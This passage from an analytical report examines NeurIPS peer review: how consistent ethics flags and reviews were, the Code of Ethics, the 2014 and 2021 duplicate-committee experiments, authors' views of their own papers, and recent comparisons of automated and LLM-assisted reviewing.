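- split: 0.61 × 0.42 = 26%, or about 52 papers
- cleared by neither: 39%, or about 79 papers.

Pairs of reviewers disagreed on 26% of papers. A typical reviewer cleared a paper 48% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about half the papers. The reviewers therefore had a partly shared idea of what an ethical issue is. Still, the disagreement gives some support to Domingos's worry that the outcome depends on who does the reviewing, though it doesn't show that the differences were ideological.

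A second question asked whether authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. For 82% of the papers, at least one reviewer said they had not. But both reviewers had said that 35% of the papers had no issue, so at least one reviewer saw an issue in only 65%. For at least 17% of the papers, therefore, a reviewer reported that the authors had failed to acknowledge an issue that neither reviewer thought existed. The most likely explanation is that the form was confusing, so the answers to this question are poor evidence of disagreement.

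### Flags that should not have been there, and papers nobody flagged

Technical reviewers agreed much less about what to flag. Only eight papers at the conference received a flag from more than one technical reviewer. An experiment on consistency, in which two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers, is a better test. One committee flagged 23 of the papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common.

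If the flags had been random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was three, and chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in fifty, so the flags carried some information. But if one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a 13% chance that the other did too, so whether a paper got an ethics review depended mostly on who read it.

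Some flags were mistakes. A few technical reviewers used the ethics flag to complain about poorly presented results. Others used it to report plagiarism, which should have gone straight to the program chairs, but the organisers had wrongly listed plagiarism as an example on the form.

Papers that needed an ethics review but that nobody flagged are harder to count. Late in the process, the program chairs searched all submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They found some of these papers but didn't publish how many, and the search could only catch problems that someone had thought of in advance.

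Bengio and colleagues recommended training technical reviewers in what to flag, revising the list of concerns and running the keyword searches early. They also wanted to give ethics reviewers clearer guidance and to include the datasets track from the start. Ethics reviewers were not meant to have to read whole papers, but many did because the section references that authors gave in the new checklist were not enough. The organisers acknowledged that separate sections on limitations and harm would make the job easier, though that same year they had let authors discuss harm anywhere in a paper.

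### What the ethics reviewers wrote

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. These were every accepted paper that had an ethics review, plus the few rejected papers whose authors chose to make their reviews public. The reviews of 215 other rejected papers stayed private.

About 22% of the reviews raised policy issues, such as missing approval from an institutional review board, the university committee that vets research on people. About 70% raised broader issues such as discrimination, privacy or surveillance. In 51% of the reviews, reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% they asked them to take steps to reduce one. They asked for additions in 64 reviews and for removals in only six, one of which suggested dropping an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive.

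In 14 reviews, the reviewer saw the problem as one shared by the whole subfield, as authors often did in their own impact discussions. One reviewer wrote that a single team shouldn't be held responsible for using a well-established dataset, while another told authors to address their field's privacy problems because their work used health data. When a reviewer objected to the withdrawn dataset Tiny Images, the authors agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it only because an earlier published paper had. The short comment probably did some good, since the next team might have copied them in turn.

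The authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews (58%) and accepted at least some of the suggestions in every reply. The response rate for all ethics reviews was much lower, at 31%. Authors whose papers had a good chance of acceptance had more reason to reply, and to be agreeable while the decision was still open.

### Later ethics reviews

The 2022 organisers adopted several of the recommendations. According to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), they kept the keyword search, published a list of withdrawn datasets, sent plagiarism cases to the program chairs and included the datasets track. But the form still let technical reviewers flag a paper without giving a reason. Of the 419 flagged papers in the main track, 115 had no area of concern specified. The ethics chairs checked these by hand and found no apparent issue in 103, about a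 quarter of all flagged main-track papers.

The datasets track had more serious problems. Its technical reviewers flagged 81 papers, and the ethics chairs confirmed issues in 31. In four of those papers, the issues were severe enough that the chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance. Some participants were still asking whether a sound paper could be rejected on ethical grounds alone, although the 2020 call for papers had allowed this two years earlier.

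Starting in 2023, technical reviewers in the main track had to name at least one area of concern. NeurIPS (2023) reports a lower flagging rate that year, and NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reports a much higher rate in 2024.

| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track only) | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
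| 2024 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |

The 2022 total comes from the 2023 chairs. Luccioni and colleagues had given figures that add up to 500, and the later chairs do not explain the difference.

The 2023 chairs took the lower rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. This is plausible for the datasets track, where the rate fell from 25% to 11%. The new form is a better explanation for the main track, where, by the chairs' count, 80 of the 362 papers flagged in 2022 had no area attached. Excluding those, the rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. The later increase to 5.5% could mean that more papers raised concerns or that technical reviewers flagged papers more readily.

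Guidance for ethics reviewers also became more specific. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* tell reviewers to treat a flag as a claim to confirm or reject, and to expect that some papers will have no problem. They also ask reviewers to consider whether a concern is specific to one culture. The 2022 and 2023 chairs did not publish figures on how often ethics reviewers agreed, so it isn't known whether clearer instructions made them more consistent.

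The formal policy has moved away from the veto that Littman described in 2020. NeurIPS (2026) states that ethics reviewers advise the program committee, which alone decides whether to accept a paper. The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the Code of Ethics. Such rejections are rare, and in past cases the authors received guidance and an invitation to resubmit.

### The Code of Ethics

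NeurIPS adopted the Code in April 2023, after publishing a provisional version the year before. Bengio, Raji and Sasha Luccioni chaired the committee. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, they thank Beygelzimer among 14 contributors but don't specify what any of them did.

Only a few of the NeurIPS rules are outright bans. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Authors must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, respect dataset licences and follow their institution's procedures for research on people. If the institution has none, they can arrange an informal review, for instance by colleagues. The Code also says that authors should not use withdrawn datasets, except to audit or criticise them, and that nobody should use surveillance to predict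 protected characteristics such as race.

Under the Code, authors need only consider or disclose most wider harms. They should consider whether their work could injure people, damage the environment or help someone discriminate, and disclose whether it could assist fraud or harassment. They can then continue the work and still comply. Some rules are stricter. People who create a dataset about real individuals should obtain explicit consent or explain why they couldn't, and NeurIPS "strongly discourages", but does not ban, work that could deny people rights such as privacy or free speech.

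Even the Code's bans are open to interpretation. A better object detector could guide missiles, but its developers can usually say truthfully that guiding missiles wasn't their main goal. The ban on facilitating illegal activity, taken literally, could cover a paper that exposes a security flaw, yet elsewhere the Code explains how to publish such papers responsibly. The NeurIPS guidelines from 2023 also acknowledge that what counts as illegal varies by country.

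Anyone can report a violation of the Code of Ethics to a NeurIPS hotline, and technical reviewers can flag one. In 2023, reviewers flagged 53 main-track papers for failing to comply with the Code. The only penalty the Code mentions is that NeurIPS may refuse to let the authors present the work. Enforcement depends heavily on what authors disclose, because a reviewer of an anonymous paper cannot check what its authors paid their crowdworkers.

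## The 2021 experiment on the consistency of reviewing

As NeurIPS grew, researchers often complained that its decisions had become more a matter of luck. Beygelzimer and her fellow program chairs tested this in 2021 by repeating an experiment from 2014, when the conference had 1,678 submissions, less than a fifth as many. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, the 2014 program chairs, describe sending about a tenth of the papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

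### How the experiment worked

The chairs picked 10% of submissions at random and gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. OpenReview, the platform that hosted the reviewing, then made a second copy of each of these papers. The chairs split the reviewers and area chairs between the copies at random and made sure that no senior area chair handled both copies of a paper.

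The committees did not know about the experiment. Authors learned of it the day before they received their reviews, and the chairs asked them to keep it secret and to answer each committee separately. If either committee recommended acceptance, the conference accepted the paper unless it had a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. Under this rule NeurIPS accepted 92 papers that it would otherwise have rejected. It rejected four papers because of fatal flaws. In two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and NeurIPS accepted the papers after their authors met conditions that both committees had set.

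Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when the first reviews came out. The committees' ethics flags rarely coincided on these papers. Authors later withdrew 118 of the 882.

### How often the committees disagreed

The two committees reached different decisions on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. To judge that figure, one needs to know how often they would have disagreed by luck alone. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, so the average acceptance rate p was 22.7%. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, the first could accept a paper that the second rejected, or the reverse, and the expected share of disagreements would be

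2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%.

The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that.

The disagreement looks worse as a share of acceptances. The committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 cases (50.6%) the other committee rejected the same paper. With random decisions, the share would have been 77.3%. The improvement over chance is again about a third, because both measures use the same 203 papers. The 23.0% figure is lower only because it also counts the many papers that both committees rejected.

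Reviewing did separate stronger papers from weaker ones to some extent, but about half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Each committee accepted 49.4% of the papers the other accepted, compared with 14.9% of those the other rejected.

The comparison with 2014 depends on how one treats withdrawn papers. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that the 118 papers withdrawn in 2021 could not produce a disagreement because their authors removed both copies. The 2014 figures cover only papers that completed the process.

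| | 2014 | 2021, all papers | 2021, without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 | 203 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Disagreement expected at random | 38.7% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Acceptances reversed by the other committee | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.6% |

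Without the withdrawn papers, the two experiments gave almost the same result at the same acceptance rate. Leaving those papers out may slightly overstate disagreement in 2021, because authors were more likely to withdraw papers that both committees disliked. Either way, there is no sign that decisions became much more arbitrary.

The comparison could have missed a moderate change, though. With only 166 papers in 2014, the difference between 25.9% and 26.6% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points in either direction. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the first report on the results by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, said there was no evidence that noise had increased or decreased, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

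### Would a more selective conference choose better papers?

Beygelzimer and her co-chairs concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary. Their evidence includes the small group of papers that the committees recommended as oral presentations or spotlights. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. Random choices would have had 0.8 in common on average, and three or more about one time in twenty. More than half of the spotlights that either committee recommended were papers that the other wanted to reject.

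The chairs could also estimate what would happen at other acceptance rates, because area chairs had marked which papers could move up or down a category.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Acceptances reversed | Improvement over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks only | 3.1% | 89% | 8% |
| All except borderline posters | 16.0% | 63% | 25% |
| Actual recommendations | 22.7% | 51% | 35% |
| Actual recommendations plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 43% | 35% |

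Even if committees choose at random, the share of reversed acceptances rises as a conference becomes more selective, so the last column is the better test. The committees also did worse on that measure at lower acceptance rates.

The results for talks may exaggerate the problem, because committees chose talks partly for their interest to a broad audience, not only for whether the paper deserved acceptance. Leaving out the borderline posters is closer to what a stricter NeurIPS would do, and it shows a smaller effect in the same direction. Some of the area chairs' markings were also out of date. In nine cases, for example, a paper had moved from "poster" to "reject" but still carried the note that it could move down.

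Accepting more papers would not increase the advantage of reviewing over random choice, so the chairs thought it would do little for consistency. An author might see it differently, because the risk that another committee would reject an accepted paper would fall from 51% to 43%.

Citations of papers submitted to the 2014 conference also suggest that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations among accepted papers (0.05), but a weak one among rejected papers (0.22). Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which would weaken any correlation, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality. But a stricter conference would have to choose among papers within that narrow range.

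### Why the committees disagreed

After the decisions, the chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs what the other committee had written and asked them to explain the difference. They received replies about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, respondents said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement. Excluding cases that area chairs had already marked as close reduces disagreement across the whole experiment from 23.0% to 16.0%.

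In other cases, the committees genuinely disagreed about the value of a contribution or the severity of its limitations. Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Those cases are more worrying than differences of taste, but the chairs did not report how common they were. Respondents stood by their own committee's decision in 45% of the answers and preferred the other's in only 7%. Both committees replied for just 18 papers, so it is hard to tell which had the better case.

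Discussion did little to increase agreement between the two committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when the first reviews came out and 0.586 at the end. For 24 papers, the reviewers within each committee were unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite conclusions.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the 2014 disagreement to individual opinion. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers of the paper recognise, the reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they removed the effect of generous and harsh reviewers, the shared part accounted for

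1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 50%

of the variation. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper and half of each score subjective, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first had accepted. That is higher than the 50% they observed, but within the margin of error. More reviewers made the simulated decisions more consistent, with diminishing returns.

### Authors disagreed too

During the same review cycle, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, including all four program chairs, surveyed NeurIPS authors about their own submissions (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022). The median author gave their own paper a 70% chance of acceptance, even though the survey told authors that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers in recent years. Predictions up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that, papers with higher predictions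 were no more likely to be accepted.

Authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. This is not necessarily a sign of bad reviewing, because co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers disagreed with each other 32% of the time. Random rankings would disagree half the time, so co-authors agreed more often than chance, but only slightly more often than authors agreed with the committees.

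Rastogi and colleagues question whether a paper has a single "true quality" that a better procedure could uncover. The survey doesn't settle this, because two papers by the same team may be close in quality, which would make them unusually hard to rank, and because authors answered the ranking question for only 35.5% of the eligible author-paper pairs. But the survey does weaken the assumption that a perfect committee would agree with the authors, and so weakens a proposal to correct review scores using authors' own rankings.

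In over 30% of responses about papers that were later rejected, authors reported a more positive view of their paper's contribution after reading the reviews. The response rate for that question was only 12.3%, so authors who found their reviews useless may not have answered.

### Authors who answered only one committee

The main weakness of the 2021 experiment is that authors knew they had two chances. Some told the chairs they would write a detailed response only to the committee that had given higher scores. For 50 papers, authors left comments only on the better-scored copy. NeurIPS accepted two of those papers, so this extreme behaviour can account for very few of the 203 disagreements.

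Smaller differences in the effort authors put into the two copies are harder to detect. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated copies, compared with 25.8% of papers outside the experiment. At the normal rate, they would have accepted about 55 more copies. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that authors' behaviour may explain the gap. If authors neglected a copy that would have been accepted with a good response, some papers that both committees would have accepted became disagreements. But neglect could also have turned a disagreement into two rejections, so its effect on the overall disagreement rate is unclear.

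The design also can't show whether either committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting their references, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. In the real experiments, both committees came from the same research community, so any prejudice they shared would have counted as consistency. Cortes and Lawrence also see some value in inconsistent mistakes, which give unfashionable kinds of paper a chance that consistent mistakes would deny them.

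### The chairs' advice

Beygelzimer and her co-chairs urged authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection, since it may reflect the process more than the paper. The later record of the papers rejected in 2014 supports this advice. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 and found 427 in other venues. The most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

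The 2021 chairs urged their successors to remember the findings before making NeurIPS more selective. They also raised two more radical ideas for debate: abolishing acceptance decisions and letting readers judge papers for themselves, or reviewing papers only for technical correctness, as the journal PLOS One does. Reviewing only for correctness would remove disputes over importance, but committees would still disagree when one missed an error, and a conference with limited space would still have to decide who presents. The chairs endorsed neither idea and said they found value in peer review.

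Cortes and Lawrence proposed a smaller change, which was to score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and let the program committee decide how to combine the scores. They also warned employers against judging researchers by their number of papers at leading conferences. Luck matters most for people early in their careers because they have few papers to average it out.

### Use of the findings in 2025 and 2026

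According to Huang, the 2014 and 2021 experiments were still the only direct measurements of this kind in October 2026. Huang tried to estimate the same quantity without duplicating any papers, by fitting a statistical model to public scores from another large conference, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), and simulating two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust upward trend despite a 24-fold increase in submissions. The ICLR estimates may be too low, because the method gave 21.9% instead of 26.6% when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper.

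The 2025 NeurIPS chairs nevertheless believed that growth was making reviewing noisier. In their account for NeurIPS, they cited the many first-time area chairs and new topics with few experienced reviewers, but they had no new measurement of consistency. They also denied rejecting good papers for lack of space, saying they had accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) uses both experiments to calibrate a comparison of reviewing systems, and finds that a lower acceptance rate leaves more to chance under the current system. This supports the 2021 chairs' argument, but it isn't independent evidence because it relies partly on their data. Slides for the NeurIPS session *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) overstate the inconsistency found in 2014, describing "little correlation" between committees whose average scores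 had a correlation of 0.55.

The 2021 results have also become a benchmark for automated reviewers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, compared their system's predictions of ICLR decisions with the agreement between the NeurIPS committees, using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The human figure was 0.66, and the system scored 0.69 on papers from 2017–2024 and 0.66 on papers from 2025. However, the system made different mistakes from the humans. On the 2025 papers, it wrongly accepted 52% of those that ICLR had rejected and wrongly rejected 17% of those that ICLR had accepted. The corresponding human rates were 17% and 52%. A conference that used the system to make decisions would therefore accept far more papers.

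Conferences are now running experiments on AI assistance instead of repeating the two-committee design. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026. In its 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without a language model, with one they can use freely, or with one that offers more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them.
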